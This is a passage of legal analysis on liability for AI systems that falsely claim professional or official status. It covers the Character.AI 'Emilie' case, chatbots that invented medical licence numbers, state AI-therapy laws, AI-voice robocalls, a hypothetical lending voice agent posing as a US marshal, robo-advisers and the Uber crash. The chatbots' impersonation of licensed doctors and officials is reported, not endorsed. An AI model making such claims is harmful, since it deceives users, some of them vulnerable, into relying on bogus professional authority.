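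The Act's wording on holding forth fits the conversation best. The character had a doctor's title, a medical degree and a licence number, and Cooley considers the threshold low because a platform can violate this part of the Act without delivering any care. But the wording fits what the character claimed in its replies, and the defendant is Character Technologies, which no user would have thought was itself a doctor.

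The board tries to connect the two by alleging that the company practises medicine "by allowing an AI system character" to talk to the public while the character holds itself out as a doctor. But "allowing" is not one of the Act's verbs. A landlord who rents a consulting room to a bogus doctor allows unlicensed practice but is not normally practising medicine. The board could still pursue the bogus doctor in that case. There is no such person behind Emilie, so if allowing is not enough, the law may not treat anyone as having claimed to be a psychiatrist.

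The board would do better to rely on what the company itself did. Character Technologies ran the model that generated every reply, and its search function presented Emilie to someone searching for psychiatry. On that view, the company made the false claims through its own service, as Frankfort Digital Services prepared bankruptcy petitions through Ziinet. The comparison is imperfect because Frankfort advertised its own legal expertise, whereas Character Technologies says it offers entertainment.

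Intent matters very little in this suit. The provision on unlawful practice mentions no state of mind and allows a court to issue an injunction without proof of injury to anyone. It is therefore no defence that the company's staff knew nothing about the conversation, or that the investigator was never fooled. A criminal charge might still require proof of a guilty state of mind.

### Fiction and disclaimers

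Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. Notices in the chats tell users that characters are not real people and that everything a character says should be treated as fiction. Other notices warn against relying on characters for professional advice. According to Dechert, another law firm, the company argues that a user who has seen these notices cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said.

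Reliance is an element of fraud, which the board has not alleged, so the argument does not address Pennsylvania's claim. The notices may still help the company show that there was no holding forth at all. An actor playing a surgeon can say "I'm a doctor" without breaking the law, because the audience understands the setting. Emilie's description suggests a similar setting, since it casts the user as a patient.

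Unlike a surgeon on a television show, a chatbot responds to the user's own symptoms. A licence number for the user's home state is also a claim about the real world, and someone who asks for one may be asking in earnest, not as part of the story. Newsday reported the state's view that users are being deceived into thinking a licensed professional is advising them. The investigator's chat cannot prove this, because he knew he was talking to a chatbot. A court would have to consider how an ordinary user, perhaps a depressed one, would understand the same replies shown with the same notices.

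The law firm Cooley warns that disclaimers may be used against a company as evidence that it knew what the law required. The firm also notes that federal regulators decide whether software is a medical device partly from its design and how people use it, so a company cannot settle the matter by calling its product something else. The Food and Drug Administration has so far left most enforcement against chatbots to the states.

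### User-made characters and Section 230

Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, and the board did not sue that user. The user gave a doctor's title to an invented character but did not claim to be a doctor, and took no part in the conversation with the investigator. It would be hard to say that the user practised medicine or held forth as a psychiatrist.

The creator's role matters more for the company's possible defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This federal statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state law, including licensing law. If a person posted a fake licence number on a social network, Section 230 would usually protect the network, and the board would have to pursue the person who posted it.

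Section 230's protection depends on who created the content. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider, and a service has no immunity for content it helped to create. The company therefore has a good argument for immunity over the words "Doctor of psychiatry" if the creator typed them. Its argument is much weaker for the licence number, which its own model generated in response to a question the creator never saw. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later.

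The title in Emilie's description is the clearest example of holding forth "through use of a title", but it is also the content that Section 230 is most likely to protect. The board can avoid this problem by relying on the replies, in which the chatbot repeated the claim to be a doctor and also claimed a degree, years of practice and a licence.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a child because they were the company's own speech. But the court suggested that the result might have been different if the child had found the videos by searching, which is how the investigator found Emilie. The decision does not bind Pennsylvania's state courts, and it concerned videos that other people had made, not text that the platform's software had written.

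### Licence numbers from five other services

Services other than Character.AI also produced such claims. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which published the results in June 2026. A reporter chose ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots from online articles and message boards. On each service, the reporter selected a ready-made doctor character or, if necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed imaginary symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

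Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when the reporter asked. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers, suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms and gave "12345" as its licence number. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to hold a medical licence in the same circumstances.

The test shows that these services could produce the claims, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The reporter asked for the licence numbers, and White does not say how many attempts each one took. Users of two of the services, Replika and Nomi.AI, have to create the characters themselves. A Replika character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after the reporter had told it that it was a doctor. The person supposedly being deceived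 had therefore supplied the false claim, which makes a charge of holding out much weaker than it would be for Dr. Jenna.

Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model produces plausible details to suit the role, just as it would invent a patient's history, and cannot check the medical board's register. This believably explains how a false licence number can appear without anyone intending it, but it also makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance. A company that can explain why its doctor characters invent licence numbers is aware that they probably will, and under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability usually counts as knowledge.

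The contrast with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also supports the board's theory of "allowing", because if some companies' models do not make such claims, the outputs depend at least partly on how a company builds and restricts its service. A chatbot can also do more harm by giving a real licence number instead of an invented one. In a report listed by the Shapiro Administration, the television station WNEP said a bot gave its journalists an actual doctor's licence number.

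### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on the board's claim.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company. An exception covers governments enforcing their regulatory powers, and it seems to include a licensing board asking for an injunction, but the board should not assume so. In a different case, a bankruptcy judge in Pennsylvania chided New Jersey's attorney general for assuming her lawsuit was immune from the pause, as Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports.

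The sale threatens the case more than the pause does, because an order against Character Technologies would achieve little if another company were running the service. On 14 October a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists these conditions, which include removing characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

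If a new owner accepts the states' condition, characters like Emilie may disappear without any court deciding whether Character Technologies practised medicine. If it does not, the board may have to bring a new case against a different defendant.

### Private suits over health advice

Many licensing statutes leave enforcement to boards and prosecutors, so a patient who received bad advice may not be able to sue under them. But California's Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs to sue a business over any "unlawful" practice, including a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue.

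The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, used this law in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). Their main claims were that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had been negligent. They also alleged that OpenAI had practised psychology without a licence by designing ChatGPT to draw out and influence their son's feelings. They identified the company as the practitioner from the start, which avoids the mistake in Nippon Life's complaint. OpenAI can still object that California's definition of psychotherapy requires a "professional relationship", and that a user who confides in a general-purpose chatbot does not have one with its operator.

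A claim of this kind has limited value. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. If the claim succeeds, the court can order the business to stop or to return money, but it cannot award damages for an injury or a death. Compensation for those harms has to come from the claims about negligence and defective products.

The lack of a licence may not help much with those claims. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of negligence, so she still had to prove that the treatment was careless. New York later changed this rule by statute, but the reasoning shows why a plaintiff cannot rely only on the fact that a chatbot's operator has no medical licence, since a licence would not have made the same answer more accurate.

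Causation is central to a 2026 suit against OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that this led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). If ChatGPT also presented itself as a doctor, that would matter mainly because it could help explain why he trusted the advice.

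### Statutes that name AI

Several legislatures have passed laws aimed at AI, so enforcers do not have to stretch rules written for human impostors. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies existing restrictions on healthcare titles to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. AB 489 does not mention state of mind. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction. Further penalties depend on the title involved. Falsely using the title of physician, for example, is already a misdemeanour.

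"Functionality" would cover Emilie's replies as well as the character's description, and "develops or deploys" identifies the company as the offender, so a California board would not need a theory of "allowing". The company could still argue that a licence number given in a role-play does not imply a licence, and could raise Section 230 as a defence for words that a user wrote.

Illinois restricts the practice of therapy rather than the use of a title. Under its 2025 therapy law, HB 1806, no individual, corporation or other entity may provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks, but they may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional regulator can impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation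 without proving intent. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether an operator "provides" therapy when a user brings a personal crisis to a general-purpose chatbot not marketed for therapy.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars an AI provider from stating or implying that its system is a therapist, psychiatrist or similar professional, or that it can provide professional mental health care. It also bars the provider from knowingly causing or programming the system to make such a claim. For a character like Emilie, Nevada would therefore have to show that the company knew of the false claims or had programmed the system to make them. It would not have to show knowledge for claims in the company's own advertising. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000 per violation.

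AB 406 separately prohibits providers from offering a system programmed to do something that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". This is a hypothetical-person rule, which makes a business liable for an output that would have been an offence if a human had produced it. Nevada does not have to prove that software can practise therapy, because the test is only whether the same conduct by a human would count as professional mental health care. The word "programmed" is open to dispute, since the operator of a general-purpose chatbot can say that it programmed the system to converse, not to treat anyone.

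According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada in banning them by 10 November 2026. The word "ban" is loose, at least for Nevada, where people may still talk to a chatbot about their troubles. Tennessee's SB 1580 targets developers and deployers that advertise or present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, so it regulates titles more than treatment. A New York bill would extend liability to advice in other licensed professions.

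As Cooley describes it, Delaware's HB 191, enacted in 2026, forbids a "nonhuman entity", including an "agent powered by artificial intelligence", to use titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse". It also bars such an entity from practising medicine or obtaining a licence to do so. Read literally, this puts the duty on the software, which cannot pay a fine or obey an injunction. To reach the operator, an enforcer would need an attribution rule or would have to argue that a company is itself a nonhuman entity. The wording allows that argument, but the law's example of a nonhuman entity is an AI agent, which suggests the term was not meant to cover companies. California avoids the problem by placing the duty on whoever develops or deploys the system.

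## Who makes an automated call, and who impersonates when a voice is synthetic?

Delaware's 2026 law puts a duty on the software, whereas the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 puts one on the person using it. The Act makes it unlawful for "any person" to make or initiate certain calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the consent of the person called. Because the Act treats the machine only as an instrument, courts don't have to decide whether a machine can "call" anyone, but they do face the difficulty of working out who used it.

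The ban on automated calls in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* covers mobile phones, hospital rooms, emergency lines and home telephones. It does not mention a state of mind, so a caller that wrongly believed it had consent has still broken the law.

### Placing a call

Philip Charvat received 30 telemarketing calls, 27 of them recorded, for EchoStar's satellite television service, which later became part of Dish Network. Independent contractors had placed all the calls, and EchoStar argued that it was not liable for what they did. A federal appeals court referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act. The FCC answered it in *The Joint Petition Filed by DISH Network, LLC* (2013).

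Four states argued that a seller initiates a call by paying someone to make it. The FCC thought this too broad, because a manufacturer might then count as initiating every call that a shop makes about its products. It decided that a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it, and that a minor role in causing the call is not enough. A seller could still be directly liable if it was closely involved, for example by giving a telemarketer comprehensive instructions on the timing and manner of a particular call.

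A seller that did not initiate a call may also be liable for it. The FCC applied ordinary agency law, under which one person agrees to act for another and under that other's control. It included cases where a seller lets the public believe that a telemarketer has authority to act for it, or ratifies what the telemarketer did. This rule connects people or companies to each other, but not a company to its software, because software cannot agree to act for anyone. The Act rarely needs that connection, because a company that uses its own software to dial a number has placed the call itself.

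Apps complicated this, because a user and a company's servers may each do part of the work. In 2015 the FCC issued an order responding to 21 requests about the Act, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015). It would consider all the circumstances, asking who physically placed the call and whether anyone else was "so involved" in placing it as to have initiated it. The FCC then applied this test to three apps:

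- YouMail sent an automatic text to people who had left its users a voicemail. The user decided whether to reply, to which callers, and most of the wording, so YouMail was not the caller.
- Glide, according to one account of how it worked, texted an invitation to everyone in a user's address book with little or no control by the user. On those facts, Glide was the caller.
- TextMe wrote its own invitations, but a user had to press a button, choose the recipients and press another button to send them. The FCC was uneasy about TextMe's control of the wording but decided that the user was the caller.

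It added that a platform's liability may also depend on whether it knowingly let clients use its service for unlawful calls.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a plumber, and the agent chooses which mobile number to ring, when to ring it and what its synthetic voice will say. The user wanted a call, as TextMe's users did, but the agent made those choices. This is closer to Glide's service, so the operator is probably the caller. If the user had supplied the number and the message, the user would probably be the caller. A plumber who advertises a number may well have consented to such a call, but an agent that rings strangers could not rely on that consent.

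### Damages of $500 a call

Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for their financial loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. The caller is liable regardless of state of mind, which affects only the size of the award: the court may award up to three times as much if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. At $500 per violation, 10,000 calls with one violation each would lead to damages of $5 million, or up to $15 million if the violations were wilful or knowing. The FCC can impose separate penalties, with up to $10,000 extra if the caller intended the violation.

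### Call-centre workers who press buttons

Long before AI voices became convincing, telemarketers were arguing about how much human involvement it takes before a call no longer counts as recorded. The argument concerned "soundboard" calls, in which a worker listens to the person who answered and presses buttons to play recorded clips in reply. The worker can also interrupt and speak directly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has its own rule on recorded telemarketing. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the company Call Assistant told the FTC that its agents on soundboard calls heard every word and could interrupt any clip. FTC staff initially advised, in 2009, that the rule did not apply to these calls because a live person controlled what was said.

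People then complained that the clips did not answer their questions, or that nobody stepped in when they asked for a human. Industry representatives admitted that one worker often handled several calls at once, and one said that call centres would not find the technology worth buying otherwise. The staff withdrew their advice in 2016. They had assumed that the clips stood in for the worker's own voice, but a worker speaking in their own voice can hold only one conversation at a time. The court dismissed a trade association's challenge without deciding whether the staff were right, because their letter was not a final decision of the agency.

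The FTC staff cared about how closely a worker followed each call, but the judge in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, treated that as irrelevant to the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A company called Yodel found customers for NorthStar, which sold home alarms. Yodel's computer dialled the numbers and passed answered calls to workers in India, who pressed buttons to play recordings in the order given by a script. Robert Braver asked twice which company was calling, and heard recorded questions about whether he was a US citizen and whether his home had at least two bedrooms.

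Yodel and NorthStar argued that the Act did not cover a system involving human interaction. The judge found no such exception in the Act's text and ruled for Braver and the other recipients, holding that Yodel had initiated the calls and that NorthStar was liable for what Yodel did. In December 2020 an FCC bureau rejected the companies' request for a more favourable interpretation. The law firm Mintz (2021) noted that the bureau discussed only calls to homes, but that the ban on calls to mobile phones uses the same words.

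The class action covered 252,765 calls, so statutory damages of $500 a call would have come to over $126 million. Orrick (2021), another law firm, reported that the alarm company settled for $1.85 million, or about $7 a call. Statutory damages are a strong threat, but defendants may pay only a small part of them.

Yodel hoped to benefit from human involvement, which had counted against LegalZoom, but it made no difference. If a company has a person supervise a dozen AI conversations, that person's presence probably won't take the calls outside the Act.

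How a call begins may matter more. In *Howard v. Republican Nat'l Comm* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a text message containing a video. The majority held that the Act covers a recorded voice only if the caller uses it to begin the call. Because the recipient had to choose to play the video, the majority found the message lawful. Judge Rawlinson dissented. The law firm Greenspoon Marder reads the decision as also allowing a call that starts with a live person and later plays a recording. A federal trial court in Illinois had reached a similar result in October 2025, according to Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*. In that case, a live operator tried to transfer a call, and a recording then warned that the number was on a do-not-call list.

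Yodel would lose even under this narrower reading, because each of its calls opened with a recorded greeting. But a call centre could have a person say hello and then hand the conversation to an AI voice. That might be enough to avoid the ban in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts.

### AI voices and the weight of FCC rulings

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) confirmed that the Act applies to voices generated by AI. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial, however human it sounds, because "a person is not speaking". It refused to make an exception for technology that claims to provide the equivalent of a live agent, relying partly on the soundboard ruling.

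Under the ruling, a business may still make AI calls if it has the recipient's consent, which must be in writing for marketing calls. The message must identify whoever is responsible for the call, and marketing messages must offer a way to opt out. None of the companies and officials who submitted comments opposed this interpretation.

A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court reduced the force of all such rulings. The case concerned the Act's rules on fax advertising. The FCC had ruled that an online fax service was not a "telephone facsimile machine", and the lower courts thought they had to follow that ruling. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial courts in private enforcement suits must interpret the Act for themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect but not having to adopt it.

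The AI-voice ruling will probably survive this. "Artificial voice" describes synthetic speech in ordinary English, and the Ninth Circuit used similar language in 2023, before the FCC ruled. The test for who initiates a call is easier to challenge. The Act contains no "so involved" test, so a court could decide that only whoever physically places the call is liable. This would protect some platforms that the FCC would treat as callers. Liability for a telemarketer acting as a seller's agent is more secure, because courts commonly read agency law into federal statutes of this kind.

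*Howard* was an early example of a court interpreting the TCPA itself. The Ninth Circuit used to defer to the FCC's view that a text message is a "call". Public Citizen's *Divided 9th Circuit holds TCPA doesn't apply to video texts* explains that in *Howard* the court reached the same conclusion independently, but ruled against the recipient on what it means to use a recorded voice.

### The cloned Biden voice

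Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that seemed to come from President Biden. The voice used his phrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and asked them to save their vote for the November election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted organising the calls (Ramer, Associated Press, 2024). He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

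The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and imposed it that September. It based the fine on a provision of the telephone Act that forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It did not rely on its new ruling about AI voices, which came out after the calls. The false-number case was probably simpler to make, because FCC rules exempt many non-commercial calls to home landlines from the consent requirement, but political callers have no similar exemption for faking a number for a harmful purpose.

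The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls and had vouched for the false number without checking it properly. According to the Georgetown Free Speech Project, Lingo faced a $2 million fine. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million and agreed to verify callers more carefully. Because the case was about Lingo's failure to check the number, the FCC did not need to prove that anyone there knew what the recording said.

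State prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate, as the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced. He initially faced 13 counts of each. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on every charge that went to trial, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

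Kramer's lawyer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, so nobody could suppress votes in it. On impersonation, the defence said that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had not put his name on the ballot, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them.

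The FCC had an easier case to prove than the prosecutors did. It did not have to show that the primary was a real election or that Biden was a candidate in it. The offences the prosecutors used depended on both points, and the status of the primary and of Biden was unusual. The FCC also decided the facts itself and needed only to find that a violation was more likely than not, while the prosecutors had to persuade a whole jury beyond reasonable doubt. The requirement of intent does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the false-number provision requires intent too. The FCC's success was incomplete in one sense, since the government has to sue to collect an unpaid fine.

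Although the voice was synthetic, prosecutors could still charge Kramer and treat the recording's words as his, because he had commissioned it and arranged the calls. He could have made the same arguments about the primary if he had recorded his own imitation of Biden.

### A debt collector that claims to be a marshal

Kramer wanted the recording to sound like Biden, but an AI system may also claim to be an official when nobody asked it to. For example, an AI voice agent that a lender uses to collect overdue loans might tell a borrower that it is a deputy United States marshal and demand payment.

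The main federal offence is in section 912 of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies to "whoever" falsely pretends to be a federal officer or employee and either acts as one or, in that role, demands or obtains money, a document or anything else of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

"Whoever" can include a company such as the lender. The call also included a demand for money, and the lender may have received a payment because of it. But the offence also requires a person who pretended, and no employee made this claim or knew about it. If a human collector had told the same lie, that element would be met, and the lender might be liable for its employee's conduct. Here, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that whatever the voice agent says on the lender's behalf is the lender's own statement.

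Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove the mental element. Pretending ordinarily implies knowing that the claim is false. Congress removed the words "with intent to defraud" from the offence in 1948, and courts have disagreed about how much of that requirement remains. Under either view, a lender that did not know what its agent was saying has a strong defence.

The Texas offence of impersonating a public servant is even harder to apply because the defendant must intend to induce someone to submit to the pretended authority or rely on the pretended official acts. Suppose the lender hears a recording of the call and leaves the agent running. It now knows that more borrowers may be deceived, but the offence requires more than knowledge. If a manager keeps the agent because frightened borrowers pay faster, a prosecutor has much better evidence of intent.

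Some false claims by chatbots would not be offences under section 912 even if a human made them. For example, a role-play character that claims to be an FBI agent, but neither acts as one nor asks for anything, meets only the first part of the offence. Laws against falsely claiming a medical licence, however, can apply to the claim alone, as in the case about Emilie.

### The FTC's rule and the suppliers of tools

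The borrower would get more help from the FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024. It forbids anyone "in or affecting commerce" to materially and falsely pose as a government body, a government officer or a business, or to falsely claim affiliation with one. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what a consumer decides to do, so a fake marshal's demand for payment would qualify.

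The rule does not require an intent to deceive, so the lender could not defend itself simply by showing that nobody meant to deceive. The FTC could argue that the lender posed as a marshal through the system it had chosen to speak to its customers, much as a business makes a call through its dialling software. It could then seek refunds, but to obtain civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, it would have to show that the lender knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the conduct was deceptive and broke the rule. The lender could deny that an unplanned remark was its own.

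The rule's reach is limited to commerce, so it probably would not have covered Kramer's calls, which sold nothing.

The FTC has been more cautious about companies that supply tools to impersonators. Its 2022 proposal would have made it unlawful to provide the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation. After objections that this could make innocent suppliers liable, the FTC left it out of the 2024 rule. In February 2024 it proposed a narrower version that would make suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that their goods or services would be used for unlawful impersonation. The same proposal would have extended the rule to impersonation of private individuals.

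Under the "reason to know" test, a company selling a general voice-cloning tool would not be liable merely because one customer cloned a bank manager's voice. It would be at greater risk if it advertised the tool for that purpose or ignored repeated complaints about the same customer. The FTC's telemarketing rule already covers those who give a telemarketer substantial help, but only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain rules. "Reason to know" would also cover a supplier that was merely careless about obvious warning signs.

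Neither test fits the developer of the lender's voice agent well. Both are meant for cases where a customer misuses the tool, and both depend on what the supplier knew about the misuse. The lender was using the agent to collect debts, as the developer expected, and the agent itself made the false claim. If the developer had seen earlier versions claim to be officials, it would have had reason to expect this to happen again, but the FTC would still have to show that the lender had used the agent "to" impersonate a marshal.

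## How were robo-advisers and driverless cars fitted into rules written for people?

Regulators of investment advice and driving have kept the duty a human would have had and named a firm to bear it. This largely avoids the problem enforcers face when a lender's voice agent claims to be a marshal and they have to work out afterwards whose claim it was. Investment law needed little change because it already regulated firms, but traffic law regulated drivers and needed much more.

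### Firms as investment advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to choose and manage investments. A customer answers questions about income, goals and tolerance for losses, and the software picks a mix of funds and adjusts it over time. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any "person", including a company, in the business of advising others about securities for pay. It is usually the company that registers, either with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state.

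States also license the individual representatives who advise clients on a firm's behalf, usually after an exam. A robo-adviser may employ no such representatives, but it must still register and owes duties to its clients. The SEC confirmed in 2017 that these include the Act's fiduciary duty, which obliges an adviser to put the client's interests first. The Supreme Court derived this duty from the Act's section on fraud, which applies to "any investment adviser", so the firm owes it whether a person or a program picks the funds. Negligence is enough to breach part of that section, so the SEC does not always have to show that anyone at the firm meant to mislead a client. A licence to practise law or medicine, by contrast, normally belongs to a human being.

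### The 2017 guidance

The SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017 but made no new rules, as InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017) reported. The guidance covered disclosure, suitability and compliance, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers* (2017).

On disclosure, the staff suggested telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and describing what it does, as Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers* explains. On suitability, they asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information to give advice in the client's best interests. If a client said she wanted no risk and the highest possible growth, a human adviser would ask which she meant. The staff suggested that a robo-adviser's software could point out the contradiction or flag it for someone at the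 firm. On compliance, they wanted firms to test their algorithms before using them and monitor them afterwards.

The SEC's guidance thus treated some of what a good human adviser does in conversation as work for the firm to do when designing its robo-adviser. The SEC did not have to decide whether software can advise anyone.

### Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Schwab

The SEC (2018) brought its first cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion and offered a strategy of selling investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. The tax benefit can shrink if the client buys much the same investment shortly before or after the sale, known as a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for transactions that might trigger wash sales, but it did not. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31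 percent of the accounts using the strategy.

Hedgeable, which managed about $81 million, had published misleading comparisons with two competitors. Its own figures covered less than 4 percent of its client accounts, and those accounts had done better than average. Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000 and Hedgeable paid $80,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Hedgeable's penalty was almost $1,000 for every million dollars it managed, compared with about $23 for Wealthfront.

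The largest case concerned Charles Schwab. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) announced that three of its subsidiaries would pay $187 million to harmed clients. Their robo-adviser had kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of clients' assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which profited from lending it. The subsidiaries told clients that a "disciplined" method determined the amount of cash, but their internal analyses showed that holding that much cash would reduce returns under most market conditions.

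In all three cases the SEC could point to something people at the firm had said or decided. None of the cases involved a bad recommendation that nobody at the firm had chosen, which is the more likely problem with a language model that writes different advice for each client. The firm would still owe its fiduciary duty, but the SEC would probably have to show that the firm had been careless in testing or supervising the model, or had misled clients about it.

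### Later changes, and Australia's qualified human

Small advisers must normally register with the states, but an SEC rule lets internet advisers register with the SEC instead. The SEC tightened this exemption in March 2024. To use it, a firm must now have a working interactive website at all times and advise more than one client through it on an ongoing basis. Firms can no longer advise up to 14 clients a year by other means. Software must generate the advice from information that the client supplies through the site, and a firm whose staff give clients their own individual advice cannot use the exemption. Under the rule, software produces the advice but the firm is the adviser, so OpenAI's argument in the Chicago case, that ChatGPT is not a person, would not help a robo-adviser.

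Australia also licenses the firm, but its training standards applied to the people who gave advice, and a fully automated service had no such person. In Regulatory Guide 255, issued in 2016, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission said it expects a firm offering automated advice to have at least one responsible manager who meets the training and competence standards for human advisers. The firm also needs someone who understands the algorithms, and a suitably qualified person to review the advice the algorithms produce.

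The licensed firm remains responsible for what customers receive, so the manager does not become the adviser. Having a qualified manager means someone at the firm can recognise bad advice. But one manager cannot read thousands of recommendations, so the protection depends on how many the firm checks and how it selects them.

The SEC has not adopted special conflict-of-interest rules for AI. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts in their use of predictive technology, including AI. Advisers that use such technology still owe the fiduciary duty on which the 2017 guidance was based.

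### The Uber death in Arizona

Traffic law had no comparable firm to apply to when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design prevented it from braking hard and relied on Vasquez to respond. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency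 braking systems. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal fault, so these findings do not show that Uber committed a crime.

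The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so he passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but recommended further analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee.

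The homicide charge against Vasquez needed no new legal theory. She was in the driver's seat and her job was to watch the road, so a prosecutor could compare her with a reasonable person doing that job. Uber contributed to the death through its decisions about braking, staffing and training, but charging Uber would have raised the harder question of when a company itself is criminally liable. If nobody had been in the driver's seat, prosecutors would have had only the case against Uber.

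### Authorising a car in Great Britain

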